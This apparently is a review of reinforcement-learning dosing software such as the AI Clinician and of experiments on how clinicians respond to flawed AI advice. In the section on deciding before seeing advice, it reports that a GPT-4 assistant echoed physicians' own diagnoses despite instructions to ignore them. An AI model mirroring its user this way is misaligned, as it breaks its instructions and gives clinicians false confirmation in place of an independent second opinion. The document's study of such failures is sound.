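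Researchers also have to estimate the doctors' probabilities, because the true ones are unknown. If the true probability is 0.30 at each step and the model gives 0.25, the weight of a ten-step match is about six times too large. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) therefore compares estimates for the AI Clinician under four models of doctors' behaviour.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their own policy, for random doses and for no treatment, and mortality was lowest where the doses agreed in all three cases. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most recommended doses are small, so a large gap mainly identifies the patients who were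 very ill.

### Objections and the developers' reply

In early 2019, Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician. Its developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied that March in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, but defended it as a demonstration of what researchers could learn from records.

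Doctors often have reasons for a treatment that they don't record. Suppose a state contains 80 patients with healthy hearts and 20 with failing hearts, and the data do not distinguish them. Doctors give plenty of fluid to the first group, of whom 10% die, and little to the second, of whom 40% die. The software therefore links plenty of fluid to lower mortality and recommends it for everyone, including the patients with failing hearts, whom it could harm. This is called confounding, and more records of the same kind would not remove it. Confounding can also bias the software against treatment. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment and many had died.

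The critics pointed out that never giving drugs often scored better than the doctors under the method used to evaluate the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the score for never giving drugs came only from the healthiest patients, and that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting from the same bias because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. That makes this bias unlikely, but it doesn't show that the AI Clinician's score is right. In the same reply, they acknowledged that "little inference can be drawn" where the software and the doctors differ.

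The states and doses are also coarse. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, they matched it on only 14%. A patient's recommended dose could therefore depend on an arbitrary technical choice. Four-hour steps are long for a patient whose blood pressure can collapse within minutes. The developers acknowledged that the steps were "quite coarse" and described them as a compromise with the available data. The data also recorded some laboratory values at the time of the blood test, before doctors could have seen the results.

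Rewards also arrive late. A patient may receive 17 sensible doses and one harmful one, then survive, and the software must evaluate all 18 from that one outcome. The critics favoured faster feedback, such as whether blood pressure stays above a target. Komorowski and colleagues answered that improving blood pressure or urine output in the short term can worsen long-term survival, which is what matters to patients. Survival is the right goal, but one outcome per patient still gives little information about any single dose.

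Finally, software may favour an action because few patients received it and those few did well. The developers tried to prevent this by excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. The policy therefore mostly recommended treatments already in use, but 5% leaves little data for evaluating it, because at that rate only one patient in 8,000 would match the policy for three steps in a row.

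The developers also checked their model by simulation, which predicted a death rate of 22.47%, compared with the actual 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the doctors' usual treatment, so the check doesn't show whether the model accurately predicts deaths under the treatments the AI Clinician would give.

### Four hazards

Dangerous decisions are easier to define than ideal ones. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a team that included the developers, defined four hazards and counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician chose them in the Boston data. The table gives the doctors' decisions:

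| Hazard | Data points with a patient at risk | Hazardous decisions by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure, no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| High blood pressure, maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid, no fluid given | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid, maximum fluid given | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

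Across 984,269 data points, doctors made 21,489 decisions that met at least one definition of hazardous, and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079, about 7% fewer. It did better on three hazards, and the difference on the third hazard in the table could be due to chance. The researchers then retrained the software with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, which reduced its total to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' total.

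These figures do not show that the software is safer than doctors. Some of the doctors' decisions were probably deliberate, as doctors may keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that some dying patients remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them, and that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The study did not compare patient outcomes after hazardous decisions with outcomes after other decisions.

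The retrained software still made thousands of hazardous recommendations because a large enough expected reward can outweigh a penalty. Zhao (2026) therefore argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that software should not represent strict clinical limits only as penalties. A hand-written rule that blocked the four actions would reduce the count to zero, but it would also block the justified exceptions.

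Festor and colleagues conclude that retraining improved safety without much loss of performance. Off-policy evaluation gave the retrained policy a value of 90, the original policy 99.5 and the doctors 0. If the scale still ran from −100 for death to +100 for survival, these values would mean that almost no patients would die under the original policy and half would die under their doctors. Actual mortality in the 2018 Boston data was about 19%, so the values only weakly support the claim about performance.

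### The silent evaluation in the NHS

The next step was to run the AI Clinician on current patients. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study in two NHS trusts that would run the software in silent mode and compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. The study received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. Decentrialz's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* lists a study that started in March 2022, was planned to end in August 2024 and expected to enrol only 15 patients. A study that small can test the connection to hospital records and reveal obvious errors, but it can't measure an effect on survival.

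According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, the registration of a follow-up study, the first study showed batches of patient data to off-duty intensive care doctors. The entry states that this let the team check the software's safety in British patients, but it gives no results. The follow-up would use the software at the bedside in four units, with a target of 64 participants. Doctors would record whether they agreed with each dose, would change their prescription, and would step in if a machine were about to give the dose automatically.

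MedPath lists the follow-up as not yet recruiting, and AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists its status as unknown, with no update since February 2023. The investigators intended the follow-up to prepare for a large randomised trial. None of these entries reports results, so they provide no evidence that the AI Clinician has improved any patient's treatment. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) describes how the developers also tested doctors' responses to its advice in a simulated intensive care unit.

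### Learned policies in 2025 and 2026

More recently, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied a narrower decision in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. They trained software to decide each hour whether to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Doctors' decisions match the software's more often when there is one yes-or-no choice instead of 25 combinations. They trained the software on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

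The software would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the software's. But this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour time steps or gave each part of the reward the same weight.

Confounding could also explain the result. The researchers calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to account for the whole result. It was a risk ratio of 1.46, so fairly modest links would be enough. One candidate is how quickly doctors drained or removed the source of infection, which the data did not include. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced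 in-hospital mortality*, said the study "does not tell us that reinforcement learning is better" than clinicians at these decisions.

A high E-value would not have settled the matter either. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies for preventing blood clots on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Importance sampling was useless because its effective sample was only 0.21% of the patients, about 94 people. Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a second model to predict how patients would do under a given policy. With a reward based on disability after three months and a penalty for early deterioration, the learned policy seemed slightly but significantly better than the doctors, with an E-value of 18.

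The apparent benefit came largely from how the reward was defined. Disability after three months depends heavily on stroke severity, and doctors treat severe strokes differently. Rhee predicted each patient's outcome from information that did not include treatment, then rewarded the policy only for doing better than predicted. The estimated improvement fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance. The correction may also have removed about a quarter of any real treatment effect, but that is too little to explain a fall of three-quarters. The E-value did not reveal the problem because it concerns factors absent from the data, whereas stroke severity was recorded and affected the reward.

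Insulin dosing suits reinforcement learning better, because clinicians can tell from blood sugar within hours whether a dose was right. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) describes a system trained on data from 5,228 patients. Its average dosing error was 0.9 units, compared with 1.97 for clinicians, but the gap was much smaller in an outside group of patients (1.90 units against 2.24). In further tests, its doses were about as good as senior clinicians' doses, or better. These tests compared the system's doses with records and clinicians' judgement, so they do not show how patients would do if the system chose their doses.

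Zhao's review, published in September 2026, finds many policies learned from records across the field, but few studies of what happens when clinicians use them. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before their software is used at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the team plans to introduce the software in clinical settings.

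Reinforcement learning has reached patients mainly through phones and wearable devices, which can, for example, adapt suggestions about exercise. Researchers can safely randomise such messages many times for the same person, but Zhao notes that they often measure the immediate response instead of lasting health. AI advice on drug doses has also reached patients. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned people with type 2 diabetes to insulin dosing guided by software or by physicians. The trial tests AI-assisted dosing in general, so it does not show that a policy learned from old records through reinforcement learning is safe.

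## Experiments on whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations

Hospitals that use imperfect software rely on clinicians to reject its bad advice. The European Union's AI Act also relies on human oversight of AI in high-risk fields such as health care. Experiments test whether clinicians reject wrong recommendations that researchers have planted.

### Sixty patients with the wrong label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. The physicians read that an AI had sorted the patients into 30 who were "highly sensitive" to a new drug and 30 who were "lowly sensitive". In fact, the drug worked equally well in both groups, with 70% of patients recovering if they took it and 20% if they didn't. For each patient, the physician saw only the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned at once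 whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

A second experiment, with different physicians, used a drug that did nothing. The recovery rate was 70 per cent with or without it, so the right answer was 0.

| Experiment and label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
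|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug (105 physicians), "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, "lowly sensitive" | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug (118 physicians), "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "lowly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

With the working drug, the AI's labels helped produce the evidence that seemed to support them. Physicians treated about 27 of the 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 17 of the 30 others, so they saw roughly 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. Anyone who compared those totals would have thought the AI was right. With the useless drug, about 21 patients recovered in each group, yet physicians still rated it 20 points higher for the "highly sensitive" patients, so misleading totals can't fully explain the difference in ratings.

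The evidence against the label was also weaker than it appears. A physician could discover the mistake by comparing the 27 treated patients in one group with the 17 in the other, but chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 28 percentage points between groups this small. A physician who initially trusted the label therefore had no strong reason to stop trusting it. Nobody had told the physicians whether the AI was validated, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been sensible for an unfamiliar disease.

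That defence doesn't apply to the useless drug. By the end, the average physician had seen about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, who recovered at the same rate, and that is enough to rule out a strong effect. Ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Many physicians may have rated the drug by the recovery rate of treated patients without subtracting the rate of untreated ones. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, and it would mislead doctors about a useless drug even without an AI.

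In the first experiment, the researchers also asked physicians about their attitudes to AI and how reliable this system seemed. Neither answer predicted how much treatment a physician gave.

### Faulty advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an LLM that OpenAI has since replaced. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

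Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Consulting the advice was voluntary, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The faulty advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so the average understates the effect in those cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

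However, the trial had no group without advice, so the gap reflects both the harm of bad advice and the benefit of good advice. If unaided doctors would have scored 79%, good advice raised scores by about six points and bad advice lowered them by about the same amount.

An earlier experiment on mammograms found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 45% among very experienced ones.

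Expertise seems to help people resist incorrect AI advice more generally. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that distinguished correct from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often lowered performance, but experts and people who were confident in their own judgement followed it less.

### Automation bias or ordinary bad advice

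Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. If so, a fall in scores after faulty AI advice would not be evidence that doctors place special trust in machines. To settle this, an experiment would have to give one group of doctors wrong advice labelled "AI", a second group the same advice labelled "colleague", and a third group no advice. If the advice misled more doctors when it was labelled "AI", the difference would be automation bias in the strict sense. The third group would show how many doctors make the same mistake without any advice.

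In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with advice written by human experts, and the advice was wrong for two of the eight. To compare the effect of labels, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

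Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI, with no significant difference between the two. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but it misled them just as often. Among radiologists, 28% got both cases with wrong advice wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Each doctor saw only two such cases, too few to tell whether some doctors are consistently gullible.

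A follow-up using the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), gave physicians only correct advice. They diagnosed more accurately when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI. If the label makes people more willing to accept correct advice, it might also make them more willing to accept wrong advice, but the study didn't test this.

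A 2026 experiment included the missing comparison group without advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared physicians who saw an AI's suggested diagnosis with physicians whose software generated one but kept it hidden. When the suggestion was wrong, 29 of 51 physicians' first diagnoses (57%) matched it if it was shown, and 19 of 47 (40%) matched it if it was hidden. Physicians often make the same mistakes as the software without seeing its suggestion, so counting every shared mistake as over-reliance would greatly exaggerate the problem. The 16-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, given the small numbers.

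Together these experiments support Zwaan and colleagues' account of the psychology. Doctors are susceptible to bad advice in general, and there is little evidence that they are more susceptible when it comes from a machine. This distinction matters less to a hospital, because software can repeat the same mistake with every similar patient. Gaube and colleagues also point out that doctors usually ask a colleague only after looking at the case themselves, whereas software may show its recommendation before they have formed an opinion.

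### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Doctors did better when the errors were extreme and they had a whole patient to assess. The team behind the AI Clinician tested 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. They then saw a recommendation, chose again, and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically.

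The researchers invented the six recommendations, so the results don't measure the AI Clinician's own safety. Four were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes cases where doctors let the dose through but asked for a senior opinion. The paper's abstract reports that doctors rejected 92%, but no senior colleague answered those requests, so this figure assumes that one would have refused the dose. Doctors let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, about six of them without asking for a senior opinion.

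Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and senior doctors 28%. Doctors wanted help in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation and in 57% after they saw an unsafe one. Much of the protection against unsafe advice, particularly for juniors, therefore depends on whether a senior doctor is available, which is less certain at night than in a simulation.

Colleagues can also persuade a doctor to accept an unsafe recommendation. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to persuade the doctor to allow the unsafe dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, agreed.

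Stopping the machine doesn't mean that the advice had no influence. The researchers measured influence as

(final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who first chooses 0.10 units of vasopressor, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 has moved a fifth of the way toward the recommendation, which gives a score of 0.2. That doctor might well stop the AI and still give nearly twice the original dose. Scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

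If unsafe advice were rare, most of the recommendations doctors blocked would be safe. For example, if 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors blocked advice at the rates in the simulation, they would block 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones. Blocking safe advice is often harmless, because the doctor gives a different reasonable dose, but any benefit of the software would be lost in those cases. The rates might also change, because doctors who rarely see an unsafe dose may stop looking for one.

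### Physicians who changed their minds

Treatment decisions often have no agreed right answer, so some experiments measure only how much advice changes clinicians' decisions. Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, gave 420 US primary care physicians a written case of possible depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The physicians judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or a referral, then read a fictitious AI tool's recommendation and decided whether to treat. The researchers also asked them whether they would have decided differently without the AI. In the table, "treat" means prescribing or referring.

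| First view | AI's recommendation | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not treat | Treat | 67% | 27% |
| Do not treat | Do not treat | 18% | 6% |
| Treat | Do not treat | 22% | 27% |
| Treat | Treat | 5% | 7% |

The AI was far more persuasive when it recommended treatment than when it advised against it. Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians may fear legal liability if they decline to act on an explicit recommendation. But judging by the published odds ratios and confidence intervals, only about 30 physicians were in the first row, and some 85% of all participants favoured treatment from the start. These physicians therefore held a minority view, perhaps with less confidence, and the AI moved them towards what most of their colleagues already thought. A case in which most physicians initially opposed treatment would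 help distinguish between the two explanations.

The physicians whom the AI persuaded to treat were the least likely to acknowledge its influence. Two-thirds changed their decision, but only about a quarter said they would have decided differently without the AI. Some may not have noticed its effect, and others may not have wanted to admit it. Asking hospital staff whether the software affects their decisions is therefore likely to underestimate its influence in some situations.

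### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common proposal is to have clinicians record their own decision before seeing the software's recommendation. In theory, this gives them a position to defend and lets them see when the software disagrees with them.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared giving physicians an AI's analysis before and after they wrote their own answers. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. In one group, the AI gave its analysis first. In the other, physicians wrote their answers first, pasted them into the system with the case, and then revised them.

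Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's output. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that matters most to a patient, the AI-first group did better by about nine points. The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so physicians who stayed closer to its answers would probably score higher. The trial therefore shows that deciding first can lower scores when the advice is good. It can't show how much deciding first protects against bad advice, because no errors were planted in the AI's output.

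In the clinician-first method, the AI's diagnoses unexpectedly shifted towards the physician's when it had read them first, despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had read them, compared with 3% when it had not. A list that repeats the physician's diagnoses is of little use as a second opinion, and the physician may take the agreement as confirmation. The simplest fix is to record the physician's answer where the model can't read it.

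Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether deciding first helps people resist wrong AI advice. The intensive care doctors chose their doses first and stopped most of the unsafe advice. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* also answered first, and usually kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong. But in the mental health experiment, most of the physicians who received AI advice to treat abandoned a view they had just recorded. The groups differed in expertise, and some errors were more obvious than others, so comparing these experiments can't isolate the effect of deciding first.

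### Confidence signals and warnings

Software could also show how uncertain each recommendation is, so that clinicians check doubtful ones more carefully. The X-ray experiment gives some reason to expect this to work. Physicians were less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong, and a visible warning might have prompted them to look again.

Such a signal helps only if the software is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong and the software marks 30 as doubtful. If 15 of the wrong ones are among those 30, a clinician who checks only the marked cases can catch three-quarters of the errors. If the marks are unrelated to accuracy, only about six of the wrong ones will be among them, and the clinician may trust the other 14 more because they are unmarked. The LLMs in the German triage test were overconfident, so their stated confidence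 would be a poor basis for such a signal.

Software can show a general warning even if it can't detect its own errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments in which participants classified images of tissue with help from a biased AI. One tested whether it matters how the AI's accuracy is presented, for example by emphasising how often it is wrong. Warnings reduced how much participants adopted the AI's bias. The tissue images and diseases were fictitious, so participants couldn't draw on medical knowledge. Clinicians who can may need the warning less. A warning may also lose its effect if it appears on every screen for a year.

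### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to help clinicians understand a recommendation and spot faulty reasoning, but they made little difference in a study of 86 intensive care doctors. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked the doctors to prescribe for written sepsis cases. In different cases, the doctors saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI's doses, or an AI's doses with a list of the patient data that had most influenced the AI. Fluid doses shifted by 90 ml an hour with the AI's advice alone and by 85 ml an hour with the explanation added. Doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the advice more closely.

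In the mock ward, every recommendation came with four kinds of explanation, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where doctors looked. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports usable data from 19 of the 38 doctors. These doctors looked at the AI's screen much more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference too small to confirm with so few doctors. The doctors also didn't look significantly more at the chart or the monitor to check unsafe advice. They seem to have recognised the unsafe doses from their own knowledge. Since nobody saw the advice without explanations, the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped.

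LLMs can give longer explanations, and the format of those explanations matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either unaided or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The ranges in the third column reflect whether the explanation was right or wrong.

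| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | Gain in accuracy over unaided radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 65% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points |

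Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists find and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so that group had better advice to follow. When the researchers included only cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, though this excluded many informative cases. An analysis that adjusted for the accuracy of the output still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

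Radiologists didn't seem to check the reasoning closely either. When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis for the wrong reasons, those who saw its step-by-step reasoning followed it 94% of the time.

The poor result for the ranked list is more useful to designers. Doctors who see a list of five diagnoses may assume that the right one is among them and be less likely to think of a sixth, even though the list seems to fit their training to consider several possible diagnoses.

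### Training

The Pakistani trial shows that faulty advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. Because every participant had been trained, the trial can't show whether training helps. A fair test would randomly assign doctors to training or no training, then give both groups the same mix of good and bad advice.

Medical schools are starting to develop such courses. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot. Gaube and colleagues suggest letting clinicians practise on cases selected to show where a particular tool is strong and where it fails. That seems more promising than general advice to be critical, which doesn't help a doctor decide which recommendation to doubt. By contrast, the mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions,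 which taught readers to trust the software just before it started making mistakes.

Festor and colleagues propose a simpler measure for the mock ward, a short briefing on the tool's benefits, limits and legal status. They think the briefing might have stopped the two junior doctors from giving in to the nurse, but they did not test it.

### Time, responsibility and familiarity

Most of these experiments used written cases, or vignettes, which differ from a working day in ways that affect how much doctors rely on the software. The intensive care doctors had about seven minutes per patient and no other work waiting. A doctor with other patients waiting and frequent interruptions might accept a recommended dose without checking it, or might ignore the software altogether, so it is hard to predict whether the experiments overestimate or underestimate reliance in practice.

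Written cases also give clinicians facts they would otherwise have to gather. In the emergency department, someone first has to think to ask the woman with low blood sugar whether she takes insulin. Everett and colleagues note that their cases left out questioning and examining patients, and that the format may also suit LLMs because their training texts often include similar cases.

Vignettes leave out responsibility for a real patient. That responsibility may make clinicians more careful, but it can also make it riskier to override software when its advice stays in the record. Ryan and colleagues cite an experiment in which knowing that the AI's output would be stored with their decision affected how far physicians deferred to it.

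The largest gap between these experiments and practice may be the clinicians' familiarity with the tool. Participants were typically new to it and used it for about an hour. Researchers also planted far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, in a quarter of the advice on the X-rays, a third in the mock ward and half in the Pakistani trial's faulty arm. A nurse who uses a triage program for two years may learn that it underrates the urgency of elderly patients' vague complaints and correct for it, or she may see it be right 500 times in a row and start accepting its recommendations without reading the chart.

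## Interviews and surveys: why clinicians accept or reject recommendations

Experiments with planted errors show how often clinicians follow bad advice but reveal little about why. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians at a large US academic hospital system to think aloud while using treatment recommendations for sepsis. Fifteen were senior physicians, three were physicians in specialist training and six were advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners.

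The recommendations came from a copy of the AI Clinician that the researchers trained on newer records from the same Boston hospital. Each clinician assessed four real patients from those records and decided whether to raise, lower or maintain the fluids and the vasopressor. They assessed the first patient without AI. For the second, they saw a recommendation in words, and for the third, they also saw a chart of the patient data behind it. For the fourth, they saw a ranking of five possible treatments, with how often doctors had chosen each. The researchers picked moments when the software's advice differed from the most common treatment.

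The clinicians fell into four groups:

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Adopted some parts and changed, rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either adopted a whole recommendation or set it aside |
| Rely | 2 | Adopted at least part of every recommendation |

Seniority didn't explain who relied on the AI and who ignored it. Both clinicians who relied on it were senior physicians, but so were five of the seven who ignored it. Each clinician saw only three recommendations, however, so someone who ignored all three might have accepted a fourth.

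Clinicians rated the AI more highly when it explained its recommendations, but they did not agree with it more often. On seven-point scales, they rated it 0.8 points more useful with the chart of patient data than with the recommendation alone, and said it did more for their confidence. They chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whichever version they saw. Clinicians who saw no advice chose the same treatment 33% of the time, so most of the agreement would probably have happened anyway. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so growing familiarity could explain some of the higher ratings.

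Explanations also seemed to make the cases harder. One physician had assumed the recommendation was based on a pressure reading, found a kidney blood test on the chart instead, and spent "more mental energy" trying to guess why.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

A treatment recommendation covers which treatments to give, how much and when, and a clinician can agree with only some of these. One physician had no objection to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids didn't work. A hospital log would record a rejection if it compared the prescription with the recommendation immediately, but might record an acceptance if it checked again two hours later.

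The result also depends on how the hospital counts advice that doctors follow only in part. Suppose software advises changing both fluids and vasopressor for 100 patients, and doctors follow both parts for 30, one part for 40 and neither for 30.

| What counts as acceptance | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Following both parts | 30% |
| Following at least one part | 70% |
| Each part counted separately | 50% |

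Partial acceptance can also produce a treatment that neither the software nor the doctor had in mind. One of the four patients was a 76-year-old woman with low blood pressure. The software recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluids, while most of the senior physicians who saw her case without AI chose more fluids and no change in vasopressor. If one of those physicians accepted only the software's advice on fluids, both treatments would stay the same, and accepting only its advice on the vasopressor would increase both. The estimated survival benefit of the AI Clinician doesn't apply to either combination, because it assumes that doctors follow the whole policy.

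Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, since the clinicians who negotiated weighed several reasonable plans and overrode the software for specific reasons. These clinicians also rated the advice more useful than the others did. But nobody knew the right treatment for these patients, so the study can't show whether the clinicians kept the good parts of the advice and rejected the bad ones.

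Software can influence a treatment decision without recommending a treatment. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested several kinds of AI display with 25 physicians in specialist training. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered diuretics, and nine of those twelve gave them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. The numbers are small, but if listing an option can change a decision, counting accepted and rejected recommendations will miss some of the software's effect.

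### Willingness to use AI and actual use

Surveys reach many more clinicians than interviews do, but the AI use they measure often doesn't involve treatment advice. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. In *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the association reports that 81% used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The most common uses were summarising medical research and documenting care, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026).

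In a much smaller survey, *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, 25 of the 42 eligible cancer doctors in Luxembourg responded (59.5%). All 25 had used an LLM for some purpose, but only five had used one to support clinical decisions.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Training Needs for AI in Primary Care* asked clinicians in the US veterans' health system to pick the three uses of AI they were most enthusiastic about. Of 170 respondents, 75% picked automated notes and 38% picked guidance during a visit. Some of the other 62% may be willing to accept such guidance but more enthusiastic about three other uses.

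*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (October 2026) reports answers from 57 clinicians, mostly in intensive care. Only 22 had used AI in practice, and 17 of them were at least moderately confident in its recommendations. Clinicians who distrust AI may never have started using it, so clinicians in general may be less confident than those who have used it.

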